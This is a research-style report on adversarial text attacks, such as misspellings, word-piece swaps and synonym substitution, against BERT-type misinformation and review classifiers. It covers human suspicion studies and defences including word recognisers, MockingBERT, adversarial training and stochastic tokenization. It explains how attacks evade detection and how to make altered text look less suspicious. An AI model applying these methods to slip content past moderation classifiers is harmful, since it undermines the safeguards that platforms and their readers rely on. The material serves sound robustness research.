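A misspelling might arouse less suspicion than a strange synonym, because people make typing errors but don't usually choose such odd words. In *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) give the example of a film review that began "graced with the kind of social texture and realism". One attack changed "graced" to "gaced", which they thought a reader might take for a typo. Another, TextFooler, produced "complied with the kind of social textures and lifelike", which they considered much more suspicious.

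The researchers tested the question on short film reviews with an average of 21 words. They altered the reviews to fool a BERT classifier, using four attacks called Pruthi, TextFooler, Alzantot and BAE. The Pruthi attack makes the four kinds of misspelling that Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton allowed their attacker. TextFooler and Alzantot both replace words with synonyms, but Alzantot uses a search method modelled on evolution.

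Crowd workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw the sentences one at a time and never saw two versions of the same one. They rated each sentence from 1 ("very confident" that a human wrote it and no computer altered it) to 5 ("very confident" that a computer altered it). The researchers had told them that some sentences contained changes to characters or words. The published table covers 603 sentences of each type, 3,015 in all. These are the mean ratings, with percentages calculated from the published counts:

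| Type of sentence | Mean rating | Rated 1 or 2 | Rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.05 | 76% | 17% |
| Alzantot (synonyms) | 2.23 | 71% | 22% |
| TextFooler (synonyms) | 2.24 | 69% | 21% |
| Pruthi (misspellings) | 2.55 | 60% | 30% |
| BAE (model's suggestions) | 2.68 | 55% | 35% |

On average, the misspellings looked less human than the synonyms from Alzantot and TextFooler. The difference between the misspellings and BAE's replacements was not statistically significant. The differences between the two synonym attacks and the original reviews were not significant either, though they came close to the threshold.

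The number of altered words doesn't seem to explain the result. The misspelt reviews shared more words with their originals (a ROUGE-1 score of 0.941) than TextFooler's (0.922) or Alzantot's (0.882), so each misspelling may be more conspicuous than a synonym. Pruthi and colleagues' rules also leave a word's first and last letters unchanged, which may help people read it but evidently doesn't prevent suspicion.

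But the workers still did not find the misspelt sentences very suspicious. They rated 60% of them as definitely or probably human, even though the instructions had mentioned altered characters. People reading social media posts get no such warning, so they may be even less suspicious of a misspelling.

### How far to trust the suspicion ratings

The workers didn't know that four out of five sentences in the study were altered. If they expected an even split, they might have marked too many altered sentences as genuine. Tonni and colleagues therefore ran a smaller survey with 750 ratings and told people that most of the sentences were altered. The mean rating rose from 2.35 to 2.60, but the order stayed the same, with 2.42 for the originals, 2.49 for Alzantot, 2.58 for TextFooler, 2.70 for misspellings and 2.79 for BAE.

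Individual ratings are much less reliable than these averages. Three workers rated each of 315 sentences, and the researchers measured their disagreement on a sentence i as

δᵢ = (sum of the distances between each rating and the median) ÷ 3

If the ratings are 1, 2 and 4, the median is 2, the distances from it are 1, 0 and 2, and their mean, δᵢ, is 1. δᵢ ranges from 0, for perfect agreement, to 1.33. Its average was 0.61, a little under halfway, which Tonni and colleagues describe as evidence of some shared intuition.

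If all three ratings were random draws from the overall distribution of scores, the average would be about 0.70, so the workers agreed only slightly more than they would have by chance. All three gave the same rating for just 43 of the 315 sentences, and they disagreed more about misspelt sentences (0.64) than about originals (0.50). Whether a misspelling looks machine-made seems to depend heavily on who reads it.

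The wording of the question also matters. Dyrmishi and colleagues asked people to choose between "written by a human" and "computer-altered", and they chose "computer-altered" for 60.3% of the altered reviews and 21.4% of the originals. In Tonni and colleagues' data, counting ratings of 4 and 5 as suspicious gives 27% for altered reviews and 17% for originals. The researchers note that counting every rating above 1 raises the figure for altered reviews to 71%, which is closer to Dyrmishi and colleagues' 60.3%. But this also classes 61% of the originals as suspicious, so the two surveys still don't match.

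The studies also disagree about which synonyms look most suspicious. Dyrmishi and colleagues' participants suspected reviews altered by TextFooler more often than those altered by BAE (61.5% against 50.6%). The later result was the reverse, and Tonni and colleagues can't explain the difference. The comparison between misspellings and synonyms comes from only one study, so another study might contradict it too.

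Ten people judged a genuine review from Morris and colleagues' data that contained "tearjerker", "brogue" and "accentuating", and five thought a computer had altered it. Tonni and colleagues suggest that the rare words may have been the reason. If so, a non-word that passes for a rare or archaic word, as "vassations" might, could still arouse suspicion.

### Similarity scores and suspicion

Automatic similarity measures somewhat predict whether readers think the meaning has been kept, but they barely predict whether readers find a text suspicious. Hauser and colleagues found that workers were more likely to accept a replacement when the usual measures rated the two words or sentences as more similar. Tonni and colleagues compared their suspicion ratings with 11 similarity measures. The strongest correlation was −0.138, for BLEURT, which accounts for about 2% of the variation in the ratings.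 A high BODEGA score is therefore almost no help in predicting whether a text looks altered.

BLEURT may also undervalue misspelt text. It gave the misspelt reviews an average of 0.126, compared with 0.448 for TextFooler's, although most of the words were intact. Nobody asked the workers whether these reviews had kept their meaning, but CWBA's judges could correct most misspellings of a similar kind. Part of XARELLO's low semantic score on propaganda might therefore come from BLEURT scoring non-words too low rather than from a loss of meaning for human readers. A human test on the same sentences could distinguish these explanations.

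An attack program can also be designed to arouse less suspicion. Tonni and colleagues trained a model to predict the workers' suspicion ratings, and its predictions correlated moderately with the real ones (0.515). They then added a limit on predicted suspicion to TextFooler and tried it on 23 reviews for which the ordinary version had produced suspicious text. Workers who compared the two versions preferred the new one in 18 cases, and its mean suspicion rating was 2.26 instead of 2.61. The experiment was small and used only real words, but it suggests that the suspicion an attack arouses depends partly on what its designers choose to measure.

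### Two linguists compare meaning and naturalness

The team behind XARELLO also built TREPAT, an attack that uses language-model rewrites, and tested it on misinformation tasks, including propaganda. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* reports 350 comparisons between TREPAT and the best older attack for the same task and victim, usually a version of BERT-ATTACK. Two linguists saw the original and both altered versions, without knowing which program had produced which. They chose the version that preserved the meaning better and the version that sounded more natural.

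| Task | Comparisons | TREPAT preferred for meaning | TREPAT preferred for naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | 165 | 64% | 53% |
| Fact-checking | 100 | 66% | 40% |
| Rumours | 41 | 69% | 52% |
| Partisan news | 44 | 75% | 59% |

The percentages leave out cases where a linguist had no preference. On the quarter of the material that both linguists judged, they agreed in 75% of clear decisions about meaning and 63% of those about naturalness, compared with 50% expected by chance. Most of the naturalness results are therefore too close to an even split to mean much.

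On fact-checking, TREPAT preserved the meaning better than BERT-ATTACK but sounded less natural, mainly because its rewrites repeated words. It changed "hannah and her sisters is an american 1986 film" to "hannah and her sisters is an american 1986 american movie", which is clumsy but accurate. BERT-ATTACK changed the year to 1987 in a sentence that otherwise reads like the original, so a reader has no reason to suspect that the claim has changed.

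These preferences are relative, so they don't show how many of either program's texts would convince anyone. The linguists also saw the changes highlighted, as the judges in the competition did.

### XARELLO's untested output

None of these studies tested readers on XARELLO's output. CWBA's test is the closest, but its judges read misspellings that a program had designed to resemble the original words. Tonni and colleagues' workers rated typing errors, which are more like "meace" than "poiseding". A sentence from XARELLO may combine a non-word with a vaguer synonym and a grammar mistake, and no experiment has tested how this combination affects readers.

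The 67 propaganda sentences examined in the XARELLO paper would be enough for a first test. Each participant would see an altered sentence once, without the original or any highlighting, and explain in their own words what it means. This would reveal misreadings, such as taking "vassations" for "vacations". The participant would then rate how likely it is that a machine altered the sentence. This question would come second because asking it first would prompt them to look for errors. A second group would do the same with the original sentences, because readers also misunderstand and distrust some unaltered propaganda.

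## Whether correction, retraining or different tokenizers remove the weakness

Word-piece attacks would achieve little, however readable their output, if software could restore the original spelling of every non-word before the classifier read the text. Published defences restore much of the accuracy that misspellings take away, but rarely all of it, and several make the classifier worse on ordinary text. Spelling correction also has no effect when XARELLO replaces "injustice" with "work", because both are real words.

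### A word recogniser in front of the classifier

Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, put a word-recognition network in front of the classifier. The recogniser reads the misspelt sentence and predicts the intended word at each position, and the classifier then labels the corrected sentence. The researchers train the two networks separately, so one recogniser can be used with several classifiers.

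The recogniser describes each word by its first letter, its last letter and a count of the letters in between. Sakaguchi and colleagues developed this design in 2017, inspired by the research on jumbled words. "Beautiful" and "beuatiful" get the same description, so swapping inner letters has no effect. For other errors, the recogniser also uses the surrounding words. Pruthi and colleagues trained it on film reviews after swapping, dropping, adding or mistyping a letter in each word.

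The main recogniser can output only 10,000 words, and it marks anything else as unknown. The researchers tried three ways of handling unknown words:

- pass the word on to the classifier as it stands,
- replace it with a neutral word such as "a", or
- ask a second recogniser, trained on more reviews, that knows 78,470 words.

They then attacked a BERT classifier that tells positive from negative film reviews. The attack program tried permitted single-letter changes one at a time until the label flipped. In the two-letter version, it kept the most damaging change and then tried every permitted change to the remaining words. The table shows the classifier's accuracy. It also shows the share of words that each corrector got wrong in a separate test, in which nearly every longer word contained an error.

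| Defence | Words wrong | No attack | One letter changed | Two letters changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |
| Training on random misspellings | – | 90.2% | 41.0% | 15.8% |
| Training on successful attacks | – | 89.6% | 47.0% | 20.2% |
| After the Deadline (a spell checker) | 11.2% | 89.0% | 67.0% | 55.0% |
| Recogniser, unknown words passed on | 10.2% | 89.8% | 68.0% | 58.5% |
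| Recogniser, second recogniser as fallback | 6.9% | 89.3% | 73.0% | 67.5% |
| Recogniser, neutral word as fallback | 10.6% | 88.3% | 75.0% | 68.0% |

The best defence recovers about two-thirds of the accuracy lost to a one-letter attack, a substantial gain, especially since the attack program could test every change against the recogniser and classifier together. But the classifier still mislabels a quarter of the reviews, compared with a tenth before the attack.

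The neutral fallback protects the classifier best even though it gets more words wrong than the second recogniser. Pruthi and colleagues explain this with a measure they call sensitivity:

sensitivity = average of (number of different outputs ÷ number of misspellings tried)

Suppose an attacker tries 100 misspellings of "beautiful", and the recogniser restores 90 of them and marks 10 as unknown. If the recogniser passes the unknown ones on, the classifier can receive 11 different inputs, any of which might flip the label. With the neutral fallback, the classifier can receive only two, "beautiful" or "a". For BERT-type classifiers, the researchers measured a sensitivity of 30.3% when the recogniser passed unknown words on, 14.7% with the second recogniser and 11.3% with the neutral word.

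However, the neutral fallback lowered BERT's accuracy on unaltered text from 89.0% to 84.0% in a test of whether two sentences mean the same, because it replaced correctly spelt names. The test had only 200 examples, so the drop represents about ten of them. A news classifier would probably have the same problem, since news articles contain many names.

The recogniser may do worse on XARELLO's non-words than these results suggest. It was trained on single typing errors inside a word, but seven of the eight non-words that Przybyła and colleagues list are at least two edits from the correct spelling. "Hypoclipically" keeps the first and last letters of the correct word but has different letters between them, and "nowredibly" changes the first letter as well. Pruthi and colleagues did not test the recogniser on such words.

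### When the nearest word is the wrong one

A simpler corrector replaces a non-word with the dictionary word that takes the fewest edits to reach. The next table applies this rule to XARELLO's eight non-words. The distances were calculated for this report and do not come from any of the studies.

| Non-word | Intended word | Examples of other words at least as close |
|---|---|---|
| hypoclipically | hypocritically (2 edits) | none found |
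| copoluded | colluded (2) | concluded (2) |
| meace | menace (1) | peace, mace (1) |
| bratently | blatantly (2) | patently, brazenly, latently (2) |
| nowredibly | credibly (3) | incredibly (3) |
| vassations | vocations (3) | cassations (1), vacations (2) |
| badn | worsen (5) | bad, ban, barn (1) |
| poiseding | reeling (5) | poisoning, poising (2) |

The rule is certain to repair only "hypoclipically", because the next-closest word, "hypothetically", is twice as far away as the intended one. For four of the others, at least one other word is as close as the intended one, so the corrector needs another way to choose.

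With "vassations", the rule picks the wrong word, "vacations". If the dictionary includes rare legal terms, the rule instead picks "cassations" (annulments of court judgments), which is only one edit away. A larger dictionary doesn't always improve correction, because it also adds wrong candidates.

Better correctors weigh the spelling against the context. They choose the word w with the highest value of

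P(w in this context) × P(someone types the non-word when they mean w)

Suppose each additional edit makes a typing error 50 times less likely. The corrector then chooses "vocations" only if the context makes it more than 50 times as likely as "vacations". The phrase "lives and ..." hardly favours it that much, and "vacations" is probably the more common word. The second factor also assumes that a person made the error, but XARELLO can replace several letters in one move, so its changes don't follow the statistics of human typing.

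Context helps spelling correctors on average. Pruthi and colleagues found that After the Deadline, which uses context, was much more robust than Hunspell, a widely used checker that doesn't. But to find the original word behind "badn" or "poiseding", a corrector would have to ignore most of the letters.

A wrong correction does not always change the label. If a sentence is full of loaded words, the classifier may flag it whether it reads "vocations" or "vacations". But when the label depends on the misspelt word, the corrector has to restore that word or choose one with a similar effect on the classifier. Correcting a misspelt "blatantly" to "patently" might keep the label the same, but correcting a misspelt "menace" to "peace" could change it as the attacker intended.

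### Replacing BERT's tokenizer

*MockingBERT* (Jezabek and Singh, 2022) compares two ways to avoid choosing a single word in advance. RobEn, a 2020 defence by Jones and colleagues, groups words with their likely misspellings and replaces every member of a group with its most frequent word. Attackers gain little by switching between spellings in the same group, but the defence can also merge different words. If "vocations" and "vacations" fell into one group, the classifier would receive "vacations" even when "vocations" was spelt correctly.

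MockingBERT, the researchers' own defence, replaces BERT's tokenizer and its table of vectors with a network that reads letters. The network predicts at each letter whether a word piece ends there, and it produces a vector for each piece. During training, it receives misspelt sentences and learns to produce the vectors BERT would have used for the correct spelling. The classifier behind it stays the same, so a service would not have to retrain it. Because the network never chooses a word, it can also produce a vector that lies between those of two possible words, and the later layers can then use context to resolve the ambiguity.

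Jezabek and Singh attacked 500 reviews from each collection, changing up to ten words per review with one edit each. They ran the attack once with letter changes only and once with added or deleted spaces as well:

| Defence | Long reviews, unaltered | Letter changes | With spaces | Short reviews, unaltered | Letter changes | With spaces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.0% | 60.6% | 58.6% | 91.4% | 42.2% | 38.8% |
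| RobEn | 78.6% | 72.0% | 53.8% | 75.8% | 72.6% | 33.8% |
| MockingBERT | 86.8% | 70.6% | 69.0% | 86.2% | 57.0% | 56.8% |

RobEn gives the best protection against changed letters, but it lowers accuracy on unaltered text by 9 to 16 points. A platform where most posts are unaltered would make far more mistakes every day in exchange for fewer under attack. MockingBERT loses less accuracy on unaltered text and handles changes to spacing better, but on short reviews it recovers less than a third of the accuracy lost to letter changes.

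MockingBERT needed both its letter-reading network and misspelt training text to improve accuracy under attack. When trained only on correct text, it scored 56.4% on the attacked long reviews, below ordinary BERT. Training ordinary BERT on misspellings lowered its accuracy under attack from 60.6% to 53.6%.

*Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) lists training on altered text, correcting text in a separate step and ignoring letter order among the main strategies for handling misspellings, and also covers large language models. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) summarises earlier comparisons in which GPT-4, a model from 2023, handled misspellings best and came close to human performance. This makes it plausible that a large model could correct "vassations" more often than older tools, but the comparisons do not show how well it would perform against a program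 that searches for its mistakes.

### Flagging unknown or surprising words

A service can also look for signs of an attack instead of repairing the text. A lexicon filter flags any word that is not on its list. It flags all eight of XARELLO's non-words, but also new names, slang, dialect spellings and typing errors.

In the film reviews used by Pruthi and colleagues, 5.25% of the words in the test reviews did not occur in the training reviews. If unknown words were spread at random, a filter that flagged every word missing from the training reviews would wrongly flag at least one word in roughly 66% of genuine 20-word reviews (1 − 0.9475²⁰). A full dictionary with lists of names would raise far fewer false alarms, but it would soon be incomplete on a site where people discuss the news.

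When attacks are rare, even a low rate of false alarms can mean that most flagged posts are harmless. Suppose that 100 of 100,000 posts contain a word-piece attack, and that a filter catches them all but also flags 1% of the harmless posts. It then flags 1,099 posts, of which 999 are harmless. The false alarms would also be spread unevenly, because someone who regularly writes in dialect could set off the filter with almost every post.

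A perplexity filter flags text that a language model finds too improbable. It needs no word list and can in principle catch bad grammar as well as non-words. Its success depends heavily on the length of the text. Suppose a 25-token sentence has a perplexity of 30, and an attack replaces one token with three pieces that each have a probability of 1 in 10,000. The sentence's perplexity rises to about 57. The same change in a 500-token article raises it only from 30 to 31, which no usable threshold would detect.

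A sentence with an unusual surname can also reach a perplexity of 57, so the filter raises much the same false alarms as the lexicon. It can also miss crude attacks, since Chen and colleagues found that their most ungrammatical attack produced text with lower perplexity than competing attacks did.

Services can send flagged text to a human moderator or to a slower and better classifier instead of deleting it. This makes a false alarm less harmful to the writer but still costs money. Neither filter is likely to catch "his own behaviour" in place of "his aggressive behaviour", because the new phrase is ordinary English.

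### Retraining on attacked text

Adversarial training adds successful attacks, with their correct labels, to the classifier's training data. It can therefore work against real-word replacements as well as misspellings. Liu and colleagues tried it with the output of CWBA, their program for swapping word pieces, and then attacked the retrained classifier:

| Task | Score under attack, before | After retraining | Edits per attack, before | After retraining |
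|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (news topics) | 3.2% | 60.3% | 17.3 | 31.2 |
| ATIS (flight enquiries) | 9.3% | 58.5% | 2.0 | 4.8 |

This is the most direct evidence that retraining helps against word-piece attacks. The retrained classifier was still far from safe, since the attack left its accuracy well below the 95.1% measured on unaltered news before retraining. But the attack needed nearly twice as many edits in each news item. Human judges had already made twice as many mistakes on CWBA's original output as on unaltered news, so the extra edits probably left fewer people able to understand the text. Liu and colleagues' table does not give the retrained model's accuracy on unaltered text, which a service would need to know before adopting it.

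In Pruthi and colleagues' tests, adversarial training raised accuracy under a one-letter attack only from 45.8% to 47.0%. They observed that the classifier learned to handle the attacked words in its training data but not new ones. Their program tries every permitted change, so a sentence counts as safe only if none of them works. CWBA instead follows gradients for a fixed number of rounds and can miss changes that would have succeeded, which may make retraining look more effective than it is.

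The InCrediblAE competition offers a comparison on misinformation tasks. Przybyła and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT, on the normal training data, attacked that data with BERT-ATTACK, and then trained the model once more on the original texts and the successful attacks together. These are the BODEGA scores against the ordinary BERT classifier and the retrained RoBERTa, where lower is better for the defender:

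| Attack | Unit changed | Propaganda, BERT | Propaganda, retrained RoBERTa | Fact-checking, BERT | Fact-checking, retrained RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | characters | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| TurQUaz | characters and spaces | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| SINAI | look-alike characters | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| BERT-ATTACK | words | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| TextTrojaners | words | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
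| OpenFact | words | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

On propaganda, DeepWordBug and TurQUaz lost more than half their scores against the retrained model, while OpenFact, the best word-based attack, lost only 9%. Misspellings are not clearly easier to fix than word replacements, though, because BERT-ATTACK, which replaces words, lost as much as the character attacks. A likely reason is that the model had trained on BERT-ATTACK's own output, whereas OpenFact combines several methods and tries another when one fails. Retraining does not always weaken an attack, and in the partisan news task SINAI's score rose from 0.24 to 0.36.

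The comparison can't show how much of the change came from the retraining, because RoBERTa also differs from BERT in its tokenizer and pretraining, and Przybyła and colleagues fine-tuned it for fewer rounds. Testing a RoBERTa fine-tuned without the attacked examples would have isolated the effect of retraining, but the competition did not include one. The fact-checking results give a reason to doubt that retraining helped, since BERT-ATTACK scored slightly higher against the RoBERTa trained on its examples than against BERT.

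Training on word replacements may still help against misspellings. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026) reports that training on text with either character noise or word noise lowered a model's sensitivity to character noise from 0.30 to 0.17. This was random noise, which is easier to withstand than changes an attacker chooses.

Retraining also increased the number of queries some attacks needed. On propaganda, TextTrojaners averaged 10,287 queries per sentence against the retrained model, up from 4,097 against BERT. A service that limits queries could stop such an attack long before it succeeds. Query limits are less effective against XARELLO once it has adapted to a classifier, because it then needs far fewer queries. Retraining the classifier would force XARELLO to adapt again, but the competition did not test how well it would do so.

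### Training on random splits

Another approach changes how the tokenizer splits words during training. A tokenizer normally splits a word the same way every time, so the model is rarely trained on a common word broken into pieces. "Revolution" may be a single token, although the vocabulary also contains "re", "v", "ol" and "ution". A ten-letter word can be tokenized in 512 ways if every fragment is in the vocabulary.

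Steger, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, fine-tuned language models on randomly split text. An existing method, StochasTok, repeatedly picks a token and divides it in two. It produces some splits more often than others and can't produce all of them. For example, it can't split "revolution" into "re", "vol" and "ution" if neither "revol" nor "volution" is in the vocabulary, because it would have to produce one of them first. The researchers therefore developed Uniform-K, which chooses with equal probability among all the ways to split a text with a given number of additional cuts.

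After ordinary fine-tuning, a Llama model with about a billion parameters correctly answered 94.0% of questions about the letters in words. Splitting the questions into word pieces at random lowered accuracy to 64.2%, and splits that a search program had chosen to mislead the model lowered it to 6.1%. Fine-tuning with Uniform-K instead gave 69.6% accuracy on the misleading splits and hardly changed accuracy on normally split text. The trained model takes no longer to run, but training takes more computation because the researchers used ten random splits of each of 10,000 examples.

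For a simplified one-layer model, they also prove an upper limit on how far new splits can change the output. The limit grows with the sensitivity of the model's layers and with the square root of the number of token edits, so four times as many edits double it. In their measurements, random splitting brought the vectors for different splits of the same word closer together, which fits the idea that it makes the model less sensitive.

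All these splits leave the spelling unchanged, whereas an attack changes it, for example from "hypocritically" to "hypoclipically". Training on random splits could teach a classifier which words usually contain fragments such as "hypoc" and "ically". This might help it with the parts of a word that an attack leaves intact, but it can't supply the letters that the attack has replaced. An ordinary user submits text, not tokens, so someone attacking an online classifier couldn't choose the splits without changing the text.

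The drop is large partly because questions about letters depend on exact spelling. On six sets of general questions, random splits lowered a larger Llama model's scores by only 2 to 7 points without any fine-tuning. *Broken Tokens?* (2025) reports a similar result for Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, which lost 2.0 and 3.6 points on two Chinese tests when the researchers split the text into single characters. Steger and colleagues cite earlier work by Geh and colleagues suggesting that fine-tuning on small, clean datasets makes such models fragile again. Most classifiers are made with this kind of fine-tuning, which is a reason to try random splits on them.

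### Removing leftover pieces

LiteToken, the program that Sun and colleagues use to find leftover tokens such as "sembly", can also remove them from a finished model without retraining it. When the normal tokenizer produces a leftover, LiteToken splits it into the smaller pieces it came from, then joins neighbouring pieces wherever the remaining vocabulary allows. The original tokenizer splits "corruptions" into "cor" and "ruptions", but with LiteToken the model receives the familiar word "corruption" and the plural ending "s".

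Removing the leftovers reduced the loss of answer quality on the researchers' misspelt questions from 1.78 points to 0.82 for Qwen-3-8B and from 0.98 to 0.29 for Qwen-3-32B. Qwen-3-8B's score on a set of unaltered questions fell only slightly, from 0.833 to 0.829, and a sample of web texts needed only about 1.5% more tokens. Removing the leftovers also saves some memory, because the model no longer has to store their vectors.

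LiteToken halves a loss that was already small, and Sun and colleagues had designed the misspellings to produce the tokens it removes, so it would help less with other misspellings. It does not restore the correct word, so an attacker could still look for harmful combinations among the remaining pieces. It also works by reversing the merges of byte pair encoding, so it would need adapting for BERT's WordPiece tokenizer, which splits the words in XARELLO's best-known examples.

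### Reading characters or bytes

A classifier that reads single letters has no word pieces to break. *When Is Noise Response Universal?* reports that, across five families of ordinary tokenizers, character noise changed the token sequence 6 to 10 times as much as word noise at the same rate. Altıntaş and colleagues found that typing errors tend to do more harm when tokenizers keep whole words as single tokens than when they use smaller pieces.

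Smaller units did not protect the classifiers in Pruthi and colleagues' study, which compared networks that read words, letters or both:

| Input | No attack | One letter changed | Two letters changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 79.2% | 58.6% | 40.2% |
| Words and letters | 80.5% | 56.6% | 35.6% |
| Letters | 70.3% | 32.6% | 14.0% |
| Word pieces (BERT) | 90.3% | 45.8% | 24.6% |

The letter-based classifier started with the lowest accuracy and lost more than half of it to a single edit. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this to the number of different inputs an attacker can create. A whole-word classifier converts almost every misspelling of "beautiful" to the same "unknown" token. With letters or word pieces, each misspelling produces a different input, and one of them may flip the label.

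This helps reconcile the result with the *TokSuite* tests, in which the byte-based model ByT5 lost the least accuracy on English spelling and grammar errors. People wrote those errors without searching for the most harmful ones. A model that reads letters can therefore handle the average misspelling well and still fail on the worst one. Pruthi and colleagues' letter network was also small and lacked the extensive pretraining of later models, so its results may not apply to them.

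Processing text letter by letter also takes more computation. A typical sentence in the propaganda task has about 150 characters but perhaps 30 tokens. Models like BERT compare every position with every other, so the number of comparisons grows from 900 to 22,500. A news article of 700 words would have over 4,000 characters, far more than the 512 positions that BERT accepts at once.

Some newer designs reduce this computation by condensing neighbouring characters into fewer vectors before the main part of the network. Jezabek and Singh suggest testing whether CANINE, Charformer and ByT5, which all work without a conventional tokenizer, gain more from training on misspelt text than BERT did. They kept BERT in their own defence because, if a new kind of misspelling appears, a service can replace MockingBERT's letter-reading network without changing the classifier. A model that reads characters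 throughout might have to be trained again.
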